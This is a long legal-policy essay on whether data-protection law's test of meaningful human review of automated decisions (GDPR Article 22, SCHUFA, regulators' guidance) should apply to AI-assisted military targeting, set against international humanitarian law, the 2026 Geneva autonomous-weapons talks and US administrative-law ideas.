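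In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), issued advice on automated risk selection, a common government practice in which software picks out people for officials to check. It accepted that agencies may do this without a specific law if a meaningful human assessment follows. Agencies must also investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically. The authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter asking the tax administration for a plan, applied the same conditions to that agency. The term "risk selection" also fairly describes what armies say their targeting software does. On the Dutch approach, the selection is acceptable because of the human review that follows, so it would not be justified if that review were empty.

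The authority has since tried to spell out what such a review involves, and in July 2025 it published practical tools for organisations (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). An earlier draft required reviewers to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority also warned that time pressure, an unclear interface and poor knowledge of the system can affect a reviewer's decision. WP251 does not mention time, although a reviewer needs it to consider all the relevant data.

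The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a paper on human oversight in September 2025. In it, the Supervisor questions the assumption that adding a person to a system makes the system safe, and examines what that person needs to intervene effectively.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has gone furthest in using the results of review to judge whether it is meaningful. Its guidance on AI requires reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the guidance says their decisions may count as solely automated. A high rate of agreement is therefore a reason to ask for evidence of that assessment, but it does not by itself show that the review was inadequate.

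The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the token-involvement rule into statute. The Act classes a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The words "in the taking of the decision" suggest that setting the parameters beforehand or hearing a complaint afterwards would not be enough. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling.

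The Act does not define "meaningful". It lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not qualify, and a government could use that power to declare a very brief check sufficient. The UK has adopted the European regulators' view of token review but, as the previous section described, has relaxed the restrictions on decisions that count as automated.

### Criteria and their sources

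No regulator or court has set a minimum number of minutes per case or a minimum override rate. The criteria they have set differ in legal weight. WP251 and the regulators' other guidance are only persuasive. The regulators' decisions and the Amsterdam ruling settled particular disputes. *Ligue des droits humains* binds every EU member state, but only on passenger data.

| Criterion | What it requires | Source |
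|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can reject the output, and does so when warranted | WP251; Dutch authority's 2025 draft |
| Competence | The reviewer is able to assess the case and the output | WP251 |
| Information | The reviewer considers all the relevant data and factors beyond the score | WP251; UK regulator's guidance on AI |
| Independent judgment | The reviewer uses the profile as one input to an individual decision | Spanish authority, Caixabank |
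| Written criteria | Reviewers have rules for interpreting an output and for departing from it | Portuguese authority, exam proctoring; *Ligue des droits humains* |
| Review of each case | A person examines every match before anyone acts on it | *Ligue des droits humains* |
| Involvement at the right stage | Setting the system's parameters does not count as review | Italian authority, Foodinho; UK Act of 2025, by implication |
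| Time and working conditions | Time pressure or an unclear interface does not undermine the assessment | Dutch authority's guidance |
| Intelligible output | The reviewer can find out why the software flagged this person | *Ligue des droits humains* |
| Contact with the person affected | The absence of any hearing counts against the controller | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Uber |
| Evidence | The controller can show from records or examples that review took place and could change results | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Uber; *Ligue des droits humains*; UK regulator's guidance on AI |
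| Extent of profiling | Whoever applies the test considers how far profiling produced the decision | UK Act of 2025 |

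## The case for applying the same reasoning to targeting

No academic work appears to apply Article 22 or the SCHUFA judgment to military targeting. The closest source is a set of slides from a military law society, ISMLLW (2025), which compares states' legal reviews of new weapons with the GDPR's data protection impact assessments. Both happen before anyone uses the system, so the comparison has little bearing on the person who later approves its output. The case for applying the civil rule to targeting therefore has to be built from the judgment itself, regulators' guidance, and campaigning organisations' reports, which mostly rely on other bodies of law.

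The argument is that approval without real review means as little from an officer as it does from a bank clerk. If an army kills people on the basis of such approvals, the law should treat the decisions as automated.

### A killing and a refused loan

If a person refused a loan deserves review by a human who could approve it, a person whom an army is about to kill has a stronger claim to review by a human who can stop the attack. This is partly because a killing cannot be undone. Article 22 lets a company automate some decisions completely because a person can reconsider them afterwards, but review of a decision to kill can only protect the target if it happens before the attack.

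Another argument is based on dignity. In a 2025 report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity even if they never made a mistake. They hold that respect for dignity depends on the process behind a killing as well as its result. In their view, someone who understands the value of a life must make the decision and treat the target as an individual rather than a collection of data points. They quote Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who warned in 2013 that delegating the decision "precludes a moment of deliberation".

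Article 22 has a similar origin. According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), the article was originally meant to protect people from being treated as mere objects, but its exceptions have made it more of a rule about when automation is allowed.

The dignity argument needs an extra step to cover decision-support systems, where a human does approve each attack. The token-involvement rule supplies that step, because an officer who only confirms that a target is male is capable of valuing a life but has not used that capacity. This seems right, but it does not settle how much deliberation is enough, and artillery crews have never considered the soldiers they shell one by one. The argument is strongest when an army claims to have picked out a particular person by name, because the army has then chosen to judge an individual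 and can fairly be asked who made the judgment.

The practical argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that reviewers catch mistakes. If they rarely do, high stakes are a reason to improve the software or use it less, rather than to rely on human review.

### Getting round a weapons treaty

By April 2025, at least 129 countries supported negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the Harvard report. A treaty needs a definition, and the report's definition depends on the absence of human approval or review. Two systems could have the same sensors, model and list of targets, but one fires at whatever it selects, while the other shows each selection to an officer, who presses a button after 20 seconds and accepts 99 out of 100. A treaty that banned only the first system would do little more than require an officer to press a button, because the second would attack almost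 all the same targets.

In SCHUFA, the CJEU rejected a reading of Article 22 that would have created a similar gap when two companies divided the work. In targeting, the work is divided between a machine and an officer, so the European regulators' warning against "fabricating human involvement" is the closer precedent.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June, Human Rights Watch applies the concern to decision support. It asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated", and calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted safeguards. It also argues that IHL presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgment. Civil regulators require nearly the same of a reviewer, although Human Rights Watch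 derives its standard from the law of war. This overlap supports applying the civil test to targeting, because it suggests that the test describes something general about decision-making, but a sceptic could equally say that the civil test is unnecessary because IHL already covers much the same ground.

The briefing also addresses the excuse that there was no time. An attacker need only take "feasible" precautions, but Human Rights Watch argues that a party should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. The briefing gives two recent examples of speed as a selling point. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, the British army tested a prototype called ASGARD that was supposed to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. In the US-led campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, American forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with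 Anthropic's language model Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials gave AI much of the credit for the campaign's pace, so it would be awkward for them to describe that pace as outside their control.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight of some systems and awareness of people's tendency to defer to machines. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after SCHUFA, a provider and a user can satisfy those duties and still produce an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act's duties concern how a company builds and runs a system, while Article 22 concerns what happened in a particular case. By analogy, a certificate that a targeting program keeps a "human in the loop" would not show that the human had really considered any given target before approving it.

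The word "solely" leaves another loophole, because an army can add a second source of intelligence and say that the machine was not the only basis. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the British campaign group Article 36 (whose name is unrelated to the GDPR), calls for stricter rules that stop AI-driven systems from serving as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. This wording is closer to the "determining role" that the CJEU found in SCHUFA, and harder to avoid with a token second source. However, it could also restrict a unit whose analysts spend an hour on every nomination and still find the software's evidence the most persuasive.

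### Forty national AI policies

The argument from consistency is that states already accept these concerns at home. *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots' research team, Automated Decision Research, identified forty states that had published policies on domestic AI and compared such documents with what states say about autonomous weapons. Norway's strategy says that people must be able to learn how a decision affecting them was made. Australia's ethics framework calls for a timely way to challenge an AI system that significantly affects someone. Article 22 is one item in the survey. The researchers conclude that states' recognition of the risks in civilian life should count as "validation" for parallel concerns in the military.

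At the weapons talks, France and Germany said that developers, commanders and operators must understand a system well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. In civil policy, explanations are also meant for the person affected. Stop Killer Robots found that the military discussion had focused on the needs of the people who operate the weapons and paid much less attention to the rights of the people the weapons might hit.

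Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta make a newer version of the argument in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (2026). They attended the same UN exchange in June 2026, in which the United States and Israel did not actively take part, and found that states still treated military AI as separate from civilian AI. Yet much military AI comes from companies that also sell to civilians, and it often runs on the same general-purpose models. Joris and colleagues would start from the principles that states have already accepted for AI and add special rules only where the military setting "genuinely" requires them.

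The consistency argument is probably strongest when it puts the burden of proof on the army. A government would then have to name the feature of war that justifies each departure from the civil standard. For example, secrecy is a good reason not to tell a suspected fighter why software flagged him, but a much weaker reason not to tell the analyst.

The civil standard also extends beyond banks and employers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that an EU directive places similar restrictions on criminal law enforcement, and that many jurisdictions outside the EU had proposed or passed limits modelled on the GDPR. Of the 19 policies it examined that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 expressly included a right to human intervention.

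But national AI strategies are easy to write, and governments that regulate automated decisions have often exempted defence. A government can admit that the risk is the same and still hold that war needs a different rule. Governments can also loosen civil law. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the solely automated decisions now allowed by default under Britain's 2025 Act include ones based on predictions of reoffending. A British minister could cite consistency with civil law as a reason to loosen the military rules.

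Automated Decision Research does not claim that civil regulation is adequate, and it accepts that transparency and outside oversight are harder to apply to armed forces. Its comparison with civil regulation makes it hard for a state to say it was unaware of the danger, but does not show that the state has agreed to anything like Article 22 in war.

### A nomination under SCHUFA's three conditions

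Suppose a program scores everyone in a territory from 1 to 100 for resemblance to known fighters and nominates everyone above a cut-off. Press reports describe Lavender roughly this way, but the Israeli military denies that account. Article 22 would apply only if a nomination were a decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects.

A targeting score could easily count as a decision in itself, because a probability that someone is a fighter is not obviously different from SCHUFA's probability that someone will repay a loan.

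The reasoning is harder to apply to targeting because many steps follow a nomination. In a paper on what the duty to verify targets requires of autonomous weapons, Sari (2026) describes target selection as a process with many stages that gradually narrows a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria. OQ's case had only a score and a refusal. Suppose the program nominates 1,000 people, analysts accept 950, and commanders then refuse to attack 380 of those because too many civilians are nearby. The nomination has settled who counts as a fighter in 95 percent of cases, but has led to a strike in only 57 percent, which is far from the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA.

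It is more sensible to treat the identification as the decision. A commander who turns down a strike to protect the neighbours has not reconsidered whether the target is a fighter, so those 380 refusals are not evidence that commanders independently reviewed the identifications.

Whether the decision is "solely" automated depends on which civil rule is applied. Under the score-as-decision rule, the analyst's involvement does not matter, just as the lender's clerk's did not in SCHUFA. The score is still solely automated if informants and intelligence officers supplied some of the data, as a credit score is when a clerk typed in a missed payment. The rule would not cover software that only retrieved and cross-referenced reports for an analyst, without evaluating anyone, so it would not cover Lavender if the Israeli description of it as "simply a database" is accurate.

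Sari argues that selection has so many stages that it is not a fully automated function even in a genuinely autonomous system, which suggests another objection. That may be a fair description of military practice, but if Article 22 were read the same way, almost no decision would count as "solely" automated, since people also choose the variables and cut-offs in credit scoring. The Italian regulator's reasoning about parameters in the Foodinho case answers this objection too.

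The token-involvement rule would apply more naturally to an army that both scores people and attacks them, and the analyst's review would then help determine whether Article 22 applies. Even the alleged 20-second check changes some results, because it removes women from the list. But it would be weak to argue that this is enough human influence to escape Article 22, since software could apply the same filter. The regulators' guidance also expects a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and an analyst who checks only for a male voice or name has not assessed whether the man is a fighter.

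A nomination can meet the condition about effects because it "similarly significantly affects" the person. It does not change anyone's legal status, and a civilian whom the program marks as a fighter is still a civilian. Death is clearly a significant effect, but the link between nomination and attack still has to be proved. In SCHUFA the CJEU could rely on a national court's finding about how banks behave, and there is no comparable public finding about how often nominations lead to attacks.

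A more serious gap is that Article 22 protects only the person whom the decision concerns. If an army bombs a man's house because of his score and kills his children, the program has evaluated only him. If software nominates a building as a target without using data about anyone in it, there may be no data subject at all. Even if the civil rule applied in full to targeting, it would leave out many of the people an attack kills.

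Even if the scoring met all three conditions, it would not necessarily be banned, because a legislature could authorise it. Under paragraph 66 of SCHUFA, the authorising law would need to require appropriate statistical methods, measures to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data, and protection against discriminatory effects. An army could do all of that without warning anyone on its list. It would be much harder for the army to give the affected person the rights to be heard and to challenge the decision, which the same paragraph also requires.

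### Disagreement over human control

The organisations on this side of the debate disagree about how much a human reviewer can achieve. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want a treaty with a general obligation to maintain "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Privacy International, in its March 2026 report, warns that human supervision "cannot act as the one solution". It argues that in a life-and-death situation, an operator may be unable to understand or oppose a very complex system in time, and may become less careful because they trust it. It also objects to focusing on the person who presses the button, and argues that control has to cover a system's whole life, including the companies that supply it and any decision-support software it relies on.

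If a unit hired more analysts and gave each an hour per nomination, it would address much of the complaint about rubber-stamping, but not Privacy International's complaint that the army had collected a whole population's personal data without a proper legal basis. The group also disputes the assumption that more data makes targeting more accurate, and cites the reporting on Lavender as a sign that more data may simply produce more targets.

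In June, Privacy International (2026) called for a moratorium on AI systems for the use of force, expressly including decision support, until international rules and effective safeguards are in place. The organization Article 36 also wants to intervene before any analyst sees a nomination, by giving people a right to refuse the use of their personal data in targeting systems. Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower than either proposal, because it restricts only what a controller may decide by machine and leaves data collection to other parts of the regulation.

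## The case that the law of war needs its own test

Opponents of borrowing from data protection law argue first that it differs from IHL in who owes duties to whom. Article 22 protects the person affected by a decision, while IHL places duties on the attacker. The First Additional Protocol, for example, addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Ali and Ramamurthy (2025), who want a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, report in *Humanity at the Crossroads* that the United States, Britain and Russia regard existing IHL as sufficient to govern new weapons.

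Someone who favours the civil rule might claim that everyone whom software nominates has an individual right to a human decision or, more narrowly, that an officer who approves a nomination without checking it has not made a decision. Most objections from the law of war defeat the first claim, but few apply to the second.

### What a commander could reasonably know

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* says that the rules on attack impose obligations on people, not on weapons. A weapon therefore does not have to make legal judgments, as long as people can use it lawfully. International humanitarian law protects civilians by imposing duties on soldiers. It does not entitle anyone, fighter or civilian, to have a human consider their case. Whether human rights law does is a separate question.

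Military lawyers also stress that the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known. A standard example is Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops burned villages in northern Norway as they retreated in 1944 because he expected the Soviet army to pursue him. The pursuit never came on the scale he feared, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in 1948 because he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" precautions are those that are practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones.

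So nobody can derive an individual right to human review from the rules on attack. But an officer who approved nominations unread would find it hard to rely on the same standard. Rendulic was wrong about the Soviet army, but he had at least formed a view of it. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. It judged proportionality by asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. An officer who never opens the file has not made reasonable use of the information available.

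A better reply is that reasonable people routinely rely on instruments. A ship's captain does not recheck the radar by eye. If tests showed that a program almost never misidentified anyone, a commander might reasonably accept its nominations with very little review of each one. Under the GDPR, classifying a decision as automated triggers a prohibition. IHL has no such trigger and requires only that the attacker do everything feasible to verify the target. So even if a token approval did not count as a decision, the attack could still be lawful because the software had verified the target well enough.

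This reply means that the lack of a decision can't settle whether the attack was lawful, though it doesn't show that a token approval is a decision. The approval still matters because of what the commander believes about it. Suppose a program nominates 100 people, and ten of them are not fighters. If analysts investigate properly and remove nine of the ten, the commander receives 91 names, one of them wrong. If they only glance at each file and remove one, the commander receives 99 names, nine of them wrong. In the second case, a commander who assumes the analysts investigated properly would put the risk of error at about 1 percent when it is about 9 percent. IHL's own test therefore gives an army a reason to find out whether its analysts investigate properly before they approve names.

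### Tanks, uniforms and phone records

Profiling under the GDPR evaluates "personal aspects" of someone, but much targeting does not involve evaluating a person. Radar traces a shell back to the gun that fired it, or a drone's camera picks out a tank. An attacker also does not need to assess the character or recent conduct of a soldier in uniform, who is a lawful target by status. A rule designed for people whom a bank has individually assessed seems poorly suited to such targeting.

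The objection holds for tanks and uniformed soldiers, because the attacker already knows their status and so does not need to evaluate them. It fails for people whom software has picked out from their phone records and contacts, because the software is estimating whether they belong to the armed group at all.

The objection does limit what a reviewer has to establish. A loan officer may consider an applicant's job, savings and explanation for a missed payment. An analyst checking a nomination based on status has to establish membership, and the person's dangerousness or recent conduct matters only as evidence of membership. But a review can still be meaningful if it covers fewer questions. The duty to verify also applies to buildings, so an officer who approves a warehouse as a target without reading the nomination has not verified it, even if the nomination contains no personal data.

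### Warning and delay

It would be absurd to give the target of an attack the GDPR's rights to express a view and contest the decision beforehand. A militant who learned that he was on a target list would move house and change his phone, and might work out which informant had reported him. The warnings that IHL sometimes requires are for civilians who may be harmed, not for the target.

This rules out any right to notice and a hearing before the strike, but it does not excuse the analyst from the review, which can take place in secret. Staff who review matches of airline passengers in the EU also do not need the passengers to know.

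Delay is a more serious matter. If a rocket crew is preparing to fire at a town, people living there may die if an attacker spends ten more minutes checking the target before attacking it. A glance at a video feed may be the only feasible check, and a rule that always required a thorough review would protect the crew while endangering the town.

Not every nomination is as urgent as that of a rocket crew. Armed forces distinguish deliberate targeting, which they plan in advance, from dynamic targeting of things that appear during an operation. Software that searches months of phone records for members of an armed group is mostly used for deliberate targeting. To spend an hour on each of 400 nominations a day, a unit would need 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That is a large team, but an army able to strike 400 targets a day could conceivably staff it. The army might reply that it doesn't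 have 50 more people with the right language and training, and that every analyst it moves to this work leaves a gap elsewhere. That could be true, and a court would have to take it seriously in deciding what was feasible.

Urgency can therefore excuse an army for acting without a proper human decision, but it doesn't make a 20-second check a proper decision. To describe a strike approved that way honestly, the unit would have to say that it relied on the software because it had no time to do anything else. A court could then ask whether that was true.

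### Missiles that nobody approves one by one

Some weapons already fire without a person approving each engagement. Ali and Ramamurthy note that the US Navy and the Israeli army use systems that detect, track and fire at incoming missiles according to parameters set in advance. A person who had to approve each interception might well be too late. If these defences are lawful, as states generally accept, IHL cannot require human approval of every engagement. This is probably the most effective argument against an individual right to a human decision, because it rests on decades of practice rather than predictions about future software.

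When a ship's automatic defence system shoots down a missile, the navy defends the result by pointing to the system's limits and to the captain's decision to switch it on, knowing what it would fire at. The navy doesn't claim that a sailor chose to shoot down each missile, and everyone can openly describe the individual interception as automatic. An army that defends a strike on a house by saying that an officer approved the target is relying on a different justification, which works only if the officer really considered the target.

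The precedent is also narrower than it may seem. An incoming missile is an immediate danger, and usually nobody is inside it. Even so, in March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. A man asleep at home is much less like an incoming missile than a jet is, so the precedent applies less well to a strike on him.

Landmines are another old example of a weapon that acts without a person choosing the victim, and Ali and Ramamurthy place them at the lowest level of autonomy. Armies had used mines for generations, but most states have since banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, so they evidently did not think the general rules on attack were enough. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked states to take a similar step for autonomous weapons by banning those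 that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Missile defences could continue under this proposal, but nobody could cite them as a precedent for automated attacks on people. The ICRC is a leading authority on IHL, so its support for special rules makes it harder to dismiss them as an import from civilian law.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

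The best-known alternative to a right to human review is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, the people who authorise or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, said in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

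"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the right level can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. That makes sense because a missile interceptor and a strike on a named man call for different amounts of thought. But this flexibility also makes the standard hard to fail. Someone could argue that 20 seconds per person was inappropriate, but the directive gives no figure or criterion that would prove it.

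The design requirement also does not ensure that anyone exercises the judgment a system allows. A system can display the whole file and give the officer an hour, and the officer can still click through in seconds. European regulators ask whether the reviewer actually influenced the result. The directive's closest equivalent is the operators' duty of care, which is much less specific about what they must examine.

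It is also unclear how far the directive applies to decision support. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Under its glossary, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it points out possible targets to an operator who then chooses among them, so a targeting aid built into a weapon is covered. A stand-alone program used by an intelligence analyst is harder to describe as part of a weapon.

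The current version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing one from 2012. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". In a June letter, Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. The government had published nothing by late September, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), and no new version appears to have followed by early December. The 2023 wording is therefore the latest that outsiders can assess.

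States that rely on existing law also point to legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews under its own policy. A reviewer could refuse to clear targeting software unless analysts had enough time and information to question it, which would achieve much of what the token-involvement rule does. But lawyers disagree about whether software that only nominates targets is a means or method of warfare. A review before deployment also cannot detect whether analysts later stop opening the files during a war.

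After deployment, command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This may not help much with a careless approval. An analyst who trusted a bad score has probably committed no war crime, because attacking civilians is a crime only if the attacker intended it or, in the view of some courts, was reckless. If the analyst committed no crime, the commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one. The commander is still responsible for his own orders, and the state for any failure to verify a target, but proving either would require records that usually only the army holds.

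### The talks in Geneva

The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. Many other states want a treaty. The main forum is the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement.

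In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2025 the group's Dutch chair had a draft that 42 states considered a sufficient basis for negotiations. More than 70 states took that view a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The states had not settled what human involvement the instrument should require. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a dispute over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

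*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons on 5 September 2026. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) reports that American and Russian diplomats had first secured the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan adds that they removed requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. The changes came on the last day, in a closed meeting to which each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers. Both articles relay the same Washington Post investigation, so they do not corroborate each other.

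The two governments' removal of the clause on human review makes it harder to argue that the law of war has its own adequate test of such review. Both are among the states that call existing law sufficient, yet they declined to write a test down, even in a non-binding text. They may have had a good reason, since the clause, depending on its wording, could have outlawed missile defences or turned every autonomous weapon into a decision-support system. But they could have asked for an exception for incoming missiles instead of removing the whole clause.

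The Convention's review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left open whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the completion date.

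Even the stronger mandate might have missed decision support, because the talks are about lethal autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch both use definitions that exclude systems in which an operator must approve each target, however briefly. The ICRC (2026) called the definition in the experts' July draft "workable and principled" and warned states not to narrow it. Accounts of the September text and the November mandate give no sign that either covers software that only makes recommendations. To cover token approval, states would have to define autonomy by what the operator does in practice or write a separate rule for decision support, and any one of the 128 parties could veto either option.

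## The case for borrowing administrative-law duties instead of an individual right

A government that wants safeguards on targeting software can put duties on its own officials, as it already does when they stop someone's benefits or revoke a licence. It does not have to wait for 128 states to agree on a treaty. On this view an attack is an exercise of public power, and the state should have to test its software, record what it did, give reasons for relying on it and investigate afterwards. The people on the target list would gain no right to a human decision, so nobody would have to warn them or hear them. The drawback is that they could not enforce any of these duties either, and much of the argument is about who could enforce them instead.

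### When programmers make the rules

American administrative law has separate procedures for individual cases and for general rules. An agency that stops a person's benefits normally has to explain why and let them respond. An agency that makes a rule for everyone normally has to publish a draft and take comments. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems decide individual cases and make general rules at the same time, without following either procedure. Programmers have to interpret a policy to turn it into code, and if they get it wrong, the software applies their mistake to everyone.

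Citron's main example is CBMS, Colorado's benefits system. Its code imposed income limits on women with breast or cervical cancer, contrary to federal law, and the state took two years to remove the limits. The system also asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. Citron obtained the state's records of corrections to the code but found no notes showing whether an official or a programmer had thought of that question.

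Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised its results. Similar systems failed in California and Texas, and Citron concluded that there is little meaningful difference between a system with such reviewers and a fully automated one. The explanation offered is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for information that contradicts it, but this does not account for all the mistakes. At least some survived because the reviewers could not change the code. Staff knew CBMS made errors, since they typed in fictitious data to get round them, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds.

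The same thing could happen with a program that nominates people for attack. Press reports say that the data used to train Lavender included some civil defence workers. If so, somebody in effect widened the definition of a militant without writing a new rule. An analyst who reviewed names one at a time, however carefully, might never notice, because each file would show only one man whose phone habits matched the pattern. The civil test of meaningful review applies to the individual case, so reviewers who met it could easily miss such a mistake.

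Citron proposed several remedies for government agencies:

- **Audit trails.** The system records the facts and rules behind every step of a decision, including who entered each fact.
- **Training and reasons.** Hearing officers learn about automation bias and must explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding.
- **Testing.** Independent experts write hypothetical cases with known answers, and the agency runs them before launch, during implementation and after every change of policy.
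- **Limits on automation.** Agencies do not automate decisions that call for judgment about particular circumstances.

The limit on automation would bar software from judging proportionality, because there is no formula for a programmer to encode. The duty to test software is harder to transfer to the military. The statute determines the right answer in a benefits case, but an army may never learn whether a man belongs to an armed group. Engineers can check that the software applies the army's definition correctly to invented people, or try it on prisoners and known civilians. Neither test would measure how often the software is wrong about a whole population in wartime.

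Records can also fail to prevent a bad policy. Citron praised Australia for embracing audit trails, and Australia later ran the unlawful Robodebt scheme.

### Due process for a missile strike

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to deprive "any person" of life without due process of law. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an American detained as an enemy fighter must have a fair chance to contest that label. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that, by the same logic, the government would have to notify terrorists and give them a hearing before firing a missile at them.

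Murphy and Radsan (2009), in *Due Process and Targeted Killing of Terrorists*, reply to Thomas that due process can come afterwards if a prior hearing is impracticable. (Radsan had been a lawyer at the CIA, whose drone strikes are the article's subject.) The article cites a 1908 case about meat that officials in Chicago had seized and destroyed as putrid. The Supreme Court did not require a hearing first, because the owners might have sold the meat in the meantime, but they could still sue for its value.

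As Pearlstein (2013) points out in *Due Process in Targeted Killing*, many due process cases concern property, and a government can compensate for lost property far more readily than for a lost life. An inquiry cannot help a man whom the army has killed by mistake, but it may bring his family compensation and stop the unit from making the same mistake again. Preventing repeated mistakes matters more with software than with the individual drone strikes that Murphy and Radsan had in mind, because one faulty program may go on to nominate thousands of other people as targets.

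Murphy and Radsan decide which procedures are due by using a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case on disability benefits. A court identifies the interests that a procedure might protect, estimates how much it would protect them, and weighs that benefit against the damage to other interests. Murphy and Radsan would let survivors sue officials for damages, but admit that state secrecy and official immunity would defeat nearly every claim. They call the courts' role "vanishingly small", and so place the main duty on the executive. They argue that someone independent should investigate every targeted killing by the CIA promptly and, as far as security allows, publicly. They suggest the CIA's inspector general, whom only the President can remove and who refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department.

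Others would involve a judge earlier. Alberto Gonzales, a former attorney general, proposed limited judicial review before the government targets its own citizens. *Targeted Killing and Judicial Review* (Vladeck, 2014) criticises the details of his plan at length. The judge would also depend heavily on the file the targeting officials had put together.

The Obama administration set a lower standard for due process than Murphy and Radsan propose. Attorney General Eric Holder said that "careful and thorough" executive review of the evidence against an American abroad amounted to due process, according to International Policy Digest. An approval given without reading the file would fail Holder's standard too, because it would not be careful. But if only the officials who order a strike judge whether the review was careful, the failure may never come to light. Murphy and Radsan's proposal is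 better mainly because it brings in someone who had no part in the decision.

### The Israeli Supreme Court's conditions

Murphy and Radsan took much of their model from *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (HCJ 769/02), which Israel's Supreme Court decided in December 2006. Two human rights groups, one Israeli and one Palestinian, had challenged the government's policy of killing members of armed organisations in the West Bank and Gaza. The court held that customary international law neither forbids all such killings nor permits them all. Under the ruling, the military must examine each one beforehand, an independent investigation must examine it afterwards, and the court can scrutinise the findings.

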